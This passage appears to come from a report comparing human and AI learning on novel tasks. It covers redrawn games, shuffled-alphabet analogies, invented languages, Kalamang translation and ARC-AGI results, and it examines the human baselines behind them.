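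Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that similar-looking things behave alike, matter more than specific knowledge, such as what a key is for. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it appears in the table, because the versions of the game that removed the general assumptions also hid other information. Hiding the meanings of objects added 2.5 minutes, and including decoys as well added another 3.4. But hiding meanings had the larger proportional effect, multiplying the time by 2.4, compared with 1.8 for the decoys. Dubey and colleagues also note that the assumptions they rank highest appear earliest in infancy, but that pattern depends on the same ranking.

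To check whether the redrawn screens were simply harder for anyone to make sense of, the researchers gave similar versions of the small game to the learning program, which supposedly started with no prior knowledge. They didn't use the larger game because it was too hard for the program. Hiding meanings, objects or usable surfaces made no significant difference, but the program needed nearly twice as many moves when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its type of neural network, which engineers built with the useful assumption that similar patches of an image should be treated similarly.

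An "untrained" human player is therefore someone who has never practised this particular game. People took eleven times as long without the visual knowledge they normally rely on. This gap is far smaller than the one between people and the program, which needed about 1,300 times as many inputs on the small game, although the comparison is rough because the figures come from different games. Some of the remaining gap may exist because people learn in a better way, but people playing the redrawn game also still knew that things fall down, that the left arrow moves a figure left and that games have goals. Turning the original game on its side raised the average time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the keys. When Dubey and colleagues hid the visual knowledge, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys all at once, they struggled to finish the game themselves, even though they had played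 an earlier version hundreds of times.

Prior knowledge can also mislead players. In another simple game, 30 people went straight to a princess, ending the game when they reached her, and missed the rewards hidden in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A maze with little to recognise

People lose much of their advantage over other animals when a task gives them little to recognise. In *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 17 people with 10 mice from an earlier study. The mice had explored a branching maze in the dark, and the people explored a virtual version in which they could see only a tile and a half ahead. In an hour, the people collected 16.4 rewards on average and the mice 18.6. About 30 per cent of each group showed a sudden insight, after which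 they navigated much more efficiently. Some people followed the walls, a trick they already knew for solving mazes, and it slowed them down.

The same study tested a DQN and o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Neither found any rewards when its input covered only its immediate surroundings. After the researchers added its coordinates and heading to the input, the DQN learned the best route in 100,000 steps, or about a minute of computing. o1-mini collected a few rewards in 600 steps, which took about seven hours. Which learned faster depends on whether one counts steps or time. Neither result shows how well the models of 2026 would do. The mice also had an advantage, because their ancestors lived in burrows.

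### A program that starts with human assumptions

Where Dubey and colleagues took knowledge away from people, Tsividis and colleagues gave some to a program. Their program, EMPA, receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. It assumes that objects come in kinds, that all objects of one kind behave alike, that objects affect each other only on contact, and that some of them chase or avoid others. It then repeats three activities:

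- Modelling. EMPA compares possible rulebooks for the game by how well each explains what has happened so far.
- Exploring. It makes plans to bring about contact between kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch.
- Planning. It simulates the future under the likeliest rulebook and looks for moves that lead to a win, giving itself credit for steps along the way, such as getting nearer to a key.

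The modelling uses Bayes' rule. EMPA treats all rulebooks as equally likely at the start, so

P(rulebook | what happened) ∝ P(what happened | rulebook)

If a blue block vanishes when the player touches it, rulebooks in which the player pushes blue blocks lose almost all their probability. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible rulebooks.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, with 20 people playing each game. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could guess its role from a picture. They measured learning efficiency as

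(levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

A player who finishes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. A player who finishes two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000, about 1,600 times lower.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two-thirds of them. An improved DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People generally finished within 1,000 actions, when the DQN was still choosing actions at random. EMPA also failed badly on many games when the researchers made it explore mostly at random.

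Comparing people with EMPA is a fairer test of learning methods than comparing them with a DQN, because people and EMPA both start with some idea of how a game works. The comparison doesn't show that a machine could get that idea by itself, since Tsividis and colleagues coded by hand the knowledge that people get from evolution and childhood. Under Chollet's measure, that knowledge would count against EMPA as priors.

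EMPA's rulebooks also used the same description language as the games, so the right rules were nearly always among its candidates. The human players didn't have this advantage, and they had to pick out the objects from a picture. On the other hand, EMPA had no built-in assumption that games usually have only one way to win, and it sometimes kept searching for others after finding one. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work in worlds that fit its assumptions less closely, and whether machines could instead learn such assumptions from experience.

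### AutumnBench

Pretraining is one way for a machine to get such knowledge without anyone writing it in, because the text includes countless descriptions of objects, goals and games. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested five pretrained models on AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble Atari games, and others imitate processes such as plants growing. The player first explores a world with no goal or score, and can reset it at any time. A test then follows, in one of three forms:

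- predicting the hidden part of a final picture, from six options;
- noticing when one of the world's rules changes;
- reaching a target arrangement without being able to reset.

The models, all current in 2025, were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3. They scored below the human baseline in every world and on all three kinds of test. That baseline was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, rather than a typical person's score. Warrier and colleagues chose it since the 517 paid participants varied a lot, often because some made little effort. On a problem with only right and wrong answers, the human score was full marks if at least five of the 20 people succeeded. Twenty people guessing at random would reach that threshold on nearly a quarter of the six-option problems. The models had only one attempt at each problem.

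The conditions also differed in ways that could favour either people or the models. People saw a moving coloured grid and had to keep up with it, while the models received the colours as text and had no time limit. Each person did five problems of the same kind and could get used to the format, while the models received one at a time.

The way people and models explored is more informative than their scores. Resetting the world or waiting to see what would happen made up about a quarter of people's distinct actions, but no more than 7 per cent of any model's. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before, as one would to check a guess. Warrier and colleagues think people used resets as experiments, but acknowledge they haven't shown that this caused people's higher scores. They also found that models often stuck to the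 rules they had inferred even after recognising that the test contradicted those rules.

These results are for models from 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Commercial games in 2026

General models also began to do well at commercial games. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that leading models, which could barely beat this card game a few months earlier, now won over 90 per cent of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest.

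GPT-6 Astra completed Portal, a puzzle game from 2007, in about 24 hours. The game stayed paused while the model was thinking, and the harness supplied its character's position (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*). In World of Warcraft, the model cleared a starting area in 40 minutes without dying by reading the server's network traffic and data files instead of looking at the screen (Downing, 2026, *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*). In a 141-hour Minecraft test, it got further than any other AI system, but spent several hours farming potatoes after an explosion (Tom's Hardware, *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*).

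All of these games have been popular for years, and players have published detailed guides to them, so a model's first attempt differs from that of a person who has never heard of the game.

Lumine 2 plays under conditions much closer to a person's. Zou (2026), in *Lumine 2*, describes an agent that sees only the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and plays in real time. Its developers trained it on over 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, about what a person would accumulate in 14 years at two hours a day. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, compares this with an average of about 27.3 hours for human players. The comparison is weak evidence about learning speed, because Lumine 2 had apparently trained on the game and the developers did not report how often it retried.

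The games missing from Lumine 2's training are better evidence. Faisal counts 14 of them among the 35 that the developers tested. Lumine 2 finished the main story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion of Cyberpunk 2077, but this is near transfer because an expansion keeps most of the original game's controls and ways of fighting. It also made hours of progress in Phantom Blade Zero, an action game that went on sale on 29 October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's article *为什么新模型发布，都要先做一个游戏？* (2026). Zou's paper appeared 33 days after that release, so the language model that Lumine 2 started from can hardly have learned from guides to the finished game, though demonstrations had been public since 2023.

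Players already know a lot about a new game in a familiar genre. Anyone who has played other action games will guess that a shrinking bar means injury, that an enemy draws back before it strikes and that a marker on the map shows where to go. Zhang (2026), in *IPR 1 Interactive Physical Reasoner*, notes that many games share physical and causal mechanisms despite looking different. *Lumine* (2025) reports that the first version of the agent, trained on Genshin Impact, completed a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves, a very similar game, without further training. The agent also finished the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, the other unseen game, which differs somewhat more from Genshin Impact because players take turns in battle. Redrawing Phantom Blade Zero as Dubey and colleagues redrew their game would show how much of Lumine 2's progress depends on conventions familiar from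 other games.

Zou reports that low-level control is no longer Lumine 2's main weakness. Its recurring failures suggest problems with memory and with learning during play. Knowing the genre helps least with these, because much of what a player has to remember and work out is specific to each game.

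## Altered alphabets, invented words and an unfamiliar language

Redrawing a game stops players from using what they know from other games. Researchers do something similar with written problems by changing a task's familiar surface but keeping its logic, so that an answer remembered from the old version is wrong in the new one. They then compare how far accuracy falls in people and in models. It should fall a lot if the solver relied on remembered answers and stay about the same if the solver has a general method.

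Accuracy can also fall because the altered version is harder in some other way. A pianist who understands music well would still play badly on a keyboard with its keys rearranged. The human group provides a partial check. If people do equally well on both versions, the change hasn't made the task harder for them, but it may still have made it harder for a model, and researchers have argued about whether it does.

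### Letter strings

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string analogies in the 1980s. The solver sees how one string changes into another and has to change a new string in the same way. Some versions keep the same kind of puzzle but use a shuffled alphabet, which is printed above the problem.

| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Order of letters | a b c d e f … | x y l k w b f z t n j r q a … |
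| Example | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w |
| Question | i j k l → ? | t n j r → ? |
| Usual answer | i j k m | t n j q |

In both versions the last letter moves one place along. Someone who reverted to the ordinary alphabet would answer the second question with t n j s.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the study that gave GPT-3 the radiation problem, also compared GPT-3 with people on letter strings, grids of digits, word pairs and stories. GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of letter-string problem. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

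Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter-string problems appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 might have been repeating memorised answers. They shuffled the alphabet and made the letters move two places instead of one. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10 per cent on four of the six types of problem. It held up on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which only require deleting or rearranging existing letters. The accuracy of 121 students stayed about the same, although Webb had expected the new problems to be much harder for people too.

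*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) describes a larger experiment with 28 alphabets that had between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols such as % and &. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4 per cent of the simplest problems right, GPT-3 48.8 per cent and GPT-4 45.2 per cent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became stranger, and worst with symbols.

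When the new string also differed from the example in one way, such as by running backwards or doubling every letter, people got only 35.8 per cent right and GPT-4 got 27.1 per cent. One such difference lowered people's accuracy far more than a new alphabet did.

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) added children to the comparison. They tested 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and four models from 2024, using the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols.

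| Percentage correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o easily beat the children in the Latin alphabet but lost to them with symbols, so their ranking in the Latin alphabet was a poor guide to which of them could cope with something new. But Stevenson and colleagues limited each of the models' answers to 10 tokens, too few to work anything out in writing, while the children could take their time.

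### Whether the models failed at analogy or at counting

Webb and colleagues had another explanation for the failures. Solving a shuffled problem requires working out how many places apart two letters are, and language models of that time were bad at counting along a list. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) found that GPT-4 could state the distance between two nearby letters of the shuffled alphabet only 10.8 per cent of the time, and that it solved 21.7 per cent of the analogies.

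Webb and colleagues then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one problem, q a h v changed to q a h m. Without being told to use code, the model wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions, which turned the first string into 12, 13, 14, 15 and the second into 12, 13, 14, 17. The last number had risen by two, and the model applied the same change to the new string. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. When it was told not to run code, its accuracy was 22.5 per cent, so the improvement came from the code. Letting GPT-4 reason in words also helped, but not enough to match people.

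GPT-4 still failed many problems when it used code, although summaries of this reply sometimes suggest otherwise. The error counts in the paper's 2024 preprint imply that it got 70 of 120 problems right, or 58 per cent. Some of the remaining errors fit the counting explanation well. GPT-4 failed nine of the ten problems that required extending a sequence by a two-place step, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the step.

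Other errors were defensible answers. In one sorting problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the question is what h r q a j should become. The intended answer is j r q a h, which puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed a valid rule of this kind, and the proportion was similar for Lewis and Mitchell's human participants.

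"Human level" was also a modest standard. Webb and colleagues' paid online participants got only 51.5 per cent of the two-place problems right, and GPT-4 with code got 30 out of 60. Hodel and West's students had apparently done well on the same problems. The students and the paid participants may have differed in ability or effort.

I think the reply succeeds against the strongest version of the criticism. If a model finds the rule and applies it once it has the letters' positions, its earlier failure is weak evidence that it can't reason by analogy. This is Firestone's distinction between performance and competence. The model could run code, but the people also had the alphabet in front of them and could count along it with a finger. Webb and colleagues also repeated the test with a newly shuffled alphabet and got nearly the same result, so GPT-4 had not simply memorised Hodel and West's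 problems.

The counting explanation may be incomplete. Stevenson and colleagues asked their models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did well at this in all three alphabets, yet its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68 to 46 per cent. The explanation could still hold if naming a neighbour is easier than measuring an unknown distance, which the analogies require.

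Lewis and Mitchell's results on grids of digits are harder to explain away. Each problem was a three-by-three grid with a pattern and one blank cell, originally always at the bottom right. When they moved the blank to other positions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 47.7 per cent, while people's went from 71.5 to 77.1. These problems don't require counting along an alphabet, and in a separate check GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to people or GPT-4. GPT-4 seems to have had a way of completing such patterns that worked much better when the missing piece came last, as it does in ordinary text.

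All of these models are now old, but *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, November 2026) tested five newer ones on Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning, solved 99.2 per cent of the one-place problems and 97.3 per cent of the two-place ones. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 solved 90.5 and 85.3 per cent. At the low end, GLM-5.3 solved 58.7 per cent of the one-place problems and 29.5 per cent of the two-place ones, well below the 51.5 per cent that people solved in Webb and colleagues' study.

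So the weakness that critics found in GPT-3 and GPT-4 is not a general feature of language models, and the best current model far exceeds the available human baseline on this task. It is less clear why performance improved. Long and colleagues don't say whether the models could run code, and they used only one shuffled alphabet. The problems had also been public for more than two years, so some models may have trained on them, although any such training didn't help GLM-5.3 much.

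Repairing a sequence with one wrong letter was the hardest two-place task for several models, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B got only 3 per cent right. Long and colleagues accepted only one answer per problem, so some of the Qwen answers they marked wrong may have followed a valid alternative rule. In 2024, GPT-4 with code got all ten of its two-place problems of this type wrong, but every answer followed such a rule.

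### Arithmetic and code under altered rules

The same method works for many other tasks. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues altered the usual assumptions behind tasks such as programming, logic and drawing. In the simplest case, arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary base 10 but 100 in base 9, where each column is worth nine times the one to its right. Carrying works the same way in both bases, but a sum memorised in base 10 gives the wrong answer in base 9.

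GPT-4 and three other models from 2023 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, so some of what they had learned transferred. They did worse than on the usual versions, and Wu and colleagues concluded that part of their skill was tied to the usual conditions. People would probably also add less accurately in base 9, because they learned to add in base 10. Such a drop shows that practice matters, but to compare models with people we also need to know how much people's performance drops.

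In a related test, RosettaBench's *Measuring learning, not memorisation* (2026) rewrites the programming language Python in an invented vocabulary, with different words for every problem. Only 2 of 16 models kept their "Learning Tax", the performance lost in switching to the new language, under 15 per cent. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small relative of the model that did so well on letter strings, scored 70 per cent in Python and 0.7 per cent on the test's core problems in the invented languages. For 14 of the models, the most common failure was labelled "PYTHON_LEAK", apparently a lapse into ordinary Python. This is one person's project and deserves less weight than the studies above, but it suggests that skill in a familiar language can be a bad guide to how a model will handle an unfamiliar one, at least among smaller models.

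### Invented words and new rules

A shuffled alphabet only changes the order of familiar letters, whereas invented words require the solver to work out what each one means and then combine them. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test on which the neural networks of the time did much worse with new combinations of familiar words than with combinations like those in their training.

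In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni showed 25 people short phrases in an invented language, each paired with a row of coloured circles. For example, "dax" went with one red circle and "dax fep" with three red circles. "Zup" appeared only by itself, with one yellow circle. A person who has worked out that "fep" means "three times" can give the right response to "zup fep", three yellow circles, without having seen those words together. People gave the correct response about four times in five. Their mistakes often followed a pattern, such as giving one circle for each word.

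A small network did about as well as the people. Lake and Baroni trained it on a long series of invented languages in which the meanings of words kept changing, so it had to infer what "dax" meant from the examples each time instead of memorising it. They also included typical human errors in its training, which partly explains why its mistakes resembled people's.

The experiment countered an old argument that neural networks cannot combine known parts systematically. It is weaker evidence about learning without preparation, because the network had practised on many languages of the same general kind as the one in the test. The people had spoken real languages all their lives but had not practised on invented ones.

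In October 2026, Gangloff and Hůla's *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* examined whether that practice also extends to a new kind of rule. They trained a small network on puzzles like Sudoku. Each puzzle is a six-by-six grid in which every row and column contains each of the numbers 1 to 6 once. Two to four further rules apply, drawn from a pool of 49. One rule might require each number in the sixth row to be three more than the number in the same column of the first row, with 1 following 6.

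Some versions of the network received a coded description of the rules, some received two solved puzzles, and some received no information about the rules. The table gives the percentage of grids that each version filled in without error.

| What was new in the test | No information | Description | Two solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
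| Pairs of rules never seen together | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule, after training on similar ones | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule, without training on similar ones | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

New combinations of known rules were barely harder for the network than new puzzles if the rules had appeared together during training. When two rules had never appeared together, accuracy fell sharply, even though the network had learned both. A test of "new combinations" can therefore be easy or hard depending on which pairs appeared in training, and outsiders can rarely check this for a large language model.

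The last two rows of the table cover the same new rules, which linked one column to another. In the easier case, training had included other links between columns. In the harder case, it had included links between rows but none between columns, and the network given a correct description did much worse than the one given none. Gangloff and Hůla think this happened because a network that had always been told the rules never needed to work them out from the grid, so it did poorly when it couldn't use the description. When they blanked out the description in half of the training cases, accuracy on the new rules rose from 34.6 to 58.8 per cent.

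Even the hardest case was not entirely new, because the network's training had already covered the idea of a link. Gangloff and Hůla also did not test people or language models, which might behave quite differently from a network with about a million adjustable weights. Their categories are still useful for the other experiments in this section. A shuffled-alphabet puzzle contains no new rule, since "move one place along" is familiar to anyone who knows the ordinary alphabet and to any model trained on it. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score therefore measures how well it applies familiar rules to new material.

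### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang is a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The linguist Eline Visser published a grammar of it in 2022, and Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a translation test around the book. A model receives the test's materials in its prompt and then translates sentences between Kalamang and English. A person can study the same materials and attempt the same sentences, so this is one of the few tests where people and models learn a large, real subject from the same source.

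According to *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024), the book has 500 pages and includes over 1,000 example sentences with translations. There is also a dictionary with more than 3,000 definitions. The book is written for linguists, so it describes how the language works without trying to teach anyone to speak it.

Scores usually come from chrF, which compares short runs of characters in a translation with those in a reference translation and gives a result between 0 and 100. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that Tanzer and colleagues' model scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang. The model couldn't take in the whole book at once, so it worked from parts of it. A linguist who did the same task scored 57.0.

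In 2024, Google announced that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the entire book in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same content. The claim became a well-known example of a model learning something new from its prompt. Aycock and colleagues point out several weaknesses in the comparison. The test had only 50 sentences in each direction, most of them short and easy, and the human translator could have learned from the test sentences while working through them. The same person, who was not fluent in Kalamang, also rated both the model's translations and their own for Google's study.

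The human baseline is also narrow because it comes from one trained linguist. Someone who has studied other grammars knows what a "clitic" is and how to read the coded notes under an example sentence. Most people would probably learn much less from the book.

To find out which part of the book the model was using, Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family, the example sentences and word pairs separately from the explanations of grammar. Their measure, chrF++, also accounts for words and their order, so these scores are not comparable with those above.

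| Materials in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the text but produced most of the benefit. Adding the explanations to them made no real difference for translation into English. It raised the score for translation from English by 3.6 points, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because the whole book contains more of the test's words than the examples alone. Across all the prompts they tried, the share of test words in the prompt predicted the scores well. They found no evidence that the model used the grammar effectively when translating.

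This doesn't show that the model couldn't use grammar at all. Short, easy sentences require little grammar once one knows the words. Adding a long list of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English to the examples improved accuracy by up to three percentage points when the task was to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one. The linguist had the whole book, so nobody knows how much of the human score came from its explanations either. People might also do well by finding a similar sentence and changing a few words, although they usually say that they learn a language's rules from a grammar.

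There seems to be no published Kalamang score for a leading 2026 model. A new test would also be harder to interpret than the first, because Visser's grammar is freely available online and newer models may have been trained on it.

Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained small models, with three to four billion weights, to translate other rare languages from dictionary entries, example sentences and short passages of grammar, then tested them on Kalamang. Their best chrF score into Kalamang was 34.6, far below the linguist's 57.0, though the models were given shorter extracts instead of the whole book. Leaving out the grammar passages, in both training and testing, lowered chrF by 1.5 points. Leaving out the example sentences lowered it by 7.3, and leaving out the dictionary by 8.4. This agrees with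 what Aycock and colleagues found, although two passages selected for each sentence are hardly a fair test of a grammar book.

The training method mattered more than the grammar did. One version of the model learned by imitating correct translations. It became the best at the languages it had practised, but on four of five unfamiliar languages it did worse than the model had before this training. Another version learned by reinforcement, earning more reward the closer its translation came to the correct one, and it did better than the original model on all five. The advantage depended on having the materials in the prompt, so Šnajdr and colleagues conclude that this version had become better at using such materials. Lake and Baroni's network had learned in a similar way from its series of invented languages, and a linguist who has worked through several grammars has had the same kind of practice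 before starting the next one.

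## Grid puzzles: the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tests

Practising on many invented languages prepares a network well for a new one. In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, a test on which such practice was supposed to be useless. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the solver sees only a few examples of it.

A puzzle usually begins with two to five pairs of grids made of coloured squares. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then receives a new grid and has two attempts to draw what the rule would make of it, with every square right. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, give an example in which the grid contains shapes with holes in them and some coloured rectangles that also have holes. A person might solve it like this:

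1. Compare the first pair of grids, and see that the shapes have changed colour.
2. Notice that shapes with the same number of holes have the same new colour.
3. Notice that the rectangle with two holes has the colour that the two-holed shapes take, so the rectangles must be a key.
4. Count the holes in each shape in the new grid, find the matching rectangle and use its colour.

Solving this puzzle requires counting and the idea of an object, but no language or facts about the world. Chollet intended all the puzzles to require only Core Knowledge, which children have by about the age of four.

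ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public puzzles and 100 private ones. Competition entrants submit a program that runs without internet access, which keeps the private puzzles from leaking. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded and that now runs the tests, keeps a separate "semi-private" set for models such as ChatGPT, which run only on their developers' computers. These puzzles could leak because they pass through the companies' systems. Some information about the private set also got out, because the organisers used the same 100 puzzles in every competition from 2020 to 2024 and released about 10,000 scores, each a small hint about which methods worked.

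The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. In one puzzle, the solver has to stack shapes on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outline.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

| Date | System | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | 20% |
| 2024 | The ARChitects, competition winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% |
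| December 2024 | o3, preview version | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 76–88% |
| May 2025 | o3, public version | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 3% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 85% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 95.8% |
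| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

The 2020 winner worked out each puzzle's rule afresh, but only by searching through combinations of simple operations that its programmer had written by hand. When a combination turned every example input into the right output, the program applied it to the new grid. Over the next few years, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score on the test still reached only about 34 per cent.

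In 2024 the leading teams turned to test-time training, which trains a network a little further on each puzzle's own example pairs so that its weights come to encode that puzzle's rule. OpenAI's o3 adapted without changing its weights, by writing out long chains of reasoning in which a model can propose a rule, check it against the examples and drop it if it fails. The preview version scored 76 per cent at an estimated $200 a puzzle and 88 per cent at about $20,000.

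Very little of this skill carried over to ARC-AGI-2. The public version of o3 scored 53 per cent on the first test and 3 per cent on the second, and Chollet and colleagues treat the second score as noise. The average human score seems to have fallen only from about 60 to about 53 per cent, although different people took the two tests under different conditions.

A comparison from late 2025 gives the clearest measure of what test-time adaptation adds, because the underlying model stayed the same. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 a puzzle. With software from the company Poetiq, it scored 54 per cent at $31 a puzzle, a gain of 23 points for 38 times the cost. The software has the model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, corrects the errors and combines several attempts, according to The Decoder's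 *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Extra reasoning is often wasted, though. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000.

By the second half of 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were scoring above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Competition entries caught up within months, although they had to run offline on four graphics processors and had 12 hours for 240 puzzles, or three minutes each. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 per cent.

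One of the other top-ranked entries, described by Frieder (2026) in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles. Frieder compressed an open model with 176 billion weights to fit the hardware. Several agents independently write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. This is program search, as in 2020, but the programs are now written by a language model rather than assembled from a fixed list of operations. By contrast, a 2026 search program with no neural network, described by Case and Danger in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved only 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles. It cost less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle.

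### When did AI pass people?

The human score usually cited for ARC-AGI-1, 98 per cent, comes from one of the two people who tried the private puzzles. The other scored 97 per cent, and nothing suggests that either was typical. Chollet and colleagues describe scores above 97 per cent as what people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution" could manage.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 1,700 online crowd-workers, most of them on five public puzzles each. On the evaluation set, the harder of the two public sets, the workers solved 47.8 per cent of puzzles at the first attempt, 60.2 per cent within two attempts and 64.2 per cent within three. AI systems get two attempts, so their scores should be compared with the 60.2 per cent figure. That figure may slightly overstate how well people do, because the public evaluation puzzles seem to be easier than the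 private ones. Individual results also varied widely, with a third of the workers solving every puzzle they tried and a sixth solving none.

The foundation's leaderboard lists the human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 100 per cent. This means that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of the nine or ten who typically tried it. If a puzzle had more than one test grid, solving part of it was enough. The online post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that no individual is known to have scored 100 per cent. It estimates the average score from a chart in the foundation's paper, which shows that about 4.8 people solved each semi-private puzzle. Dividing 4.8 by nine gives 53 per cent, and dividing it by ten gives 48. The estimate depends heavily on how many people tried each puzzle, and would be 69 per cent if only seven had attempted a typical semi-private one.

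| Test | Human result | AI passed it no later than |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 60%: average crowd-worker, two attempts | December 2024 (o3 preview, 76%) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98%: the better of two testers | June 2026 (Claude Fable 5, 98.5%) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 53%: estimated average, semi-private set | End of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software, 54%) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 75%: average over the whole test, including the easy public puzzles | Early 2026 (Gemini Deep Think, 85%) |
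| ARC-AGI-2 | 100%: two or more people solved each puzzle | Not by November 2026 (GPT-6.2, 95.8%) |

The date when AI passed people on ARC-AGI-1 varies by a year and a half depending on the human baseline used. On ARC-AGI-2, AI has passed people by some baselines but not by others.

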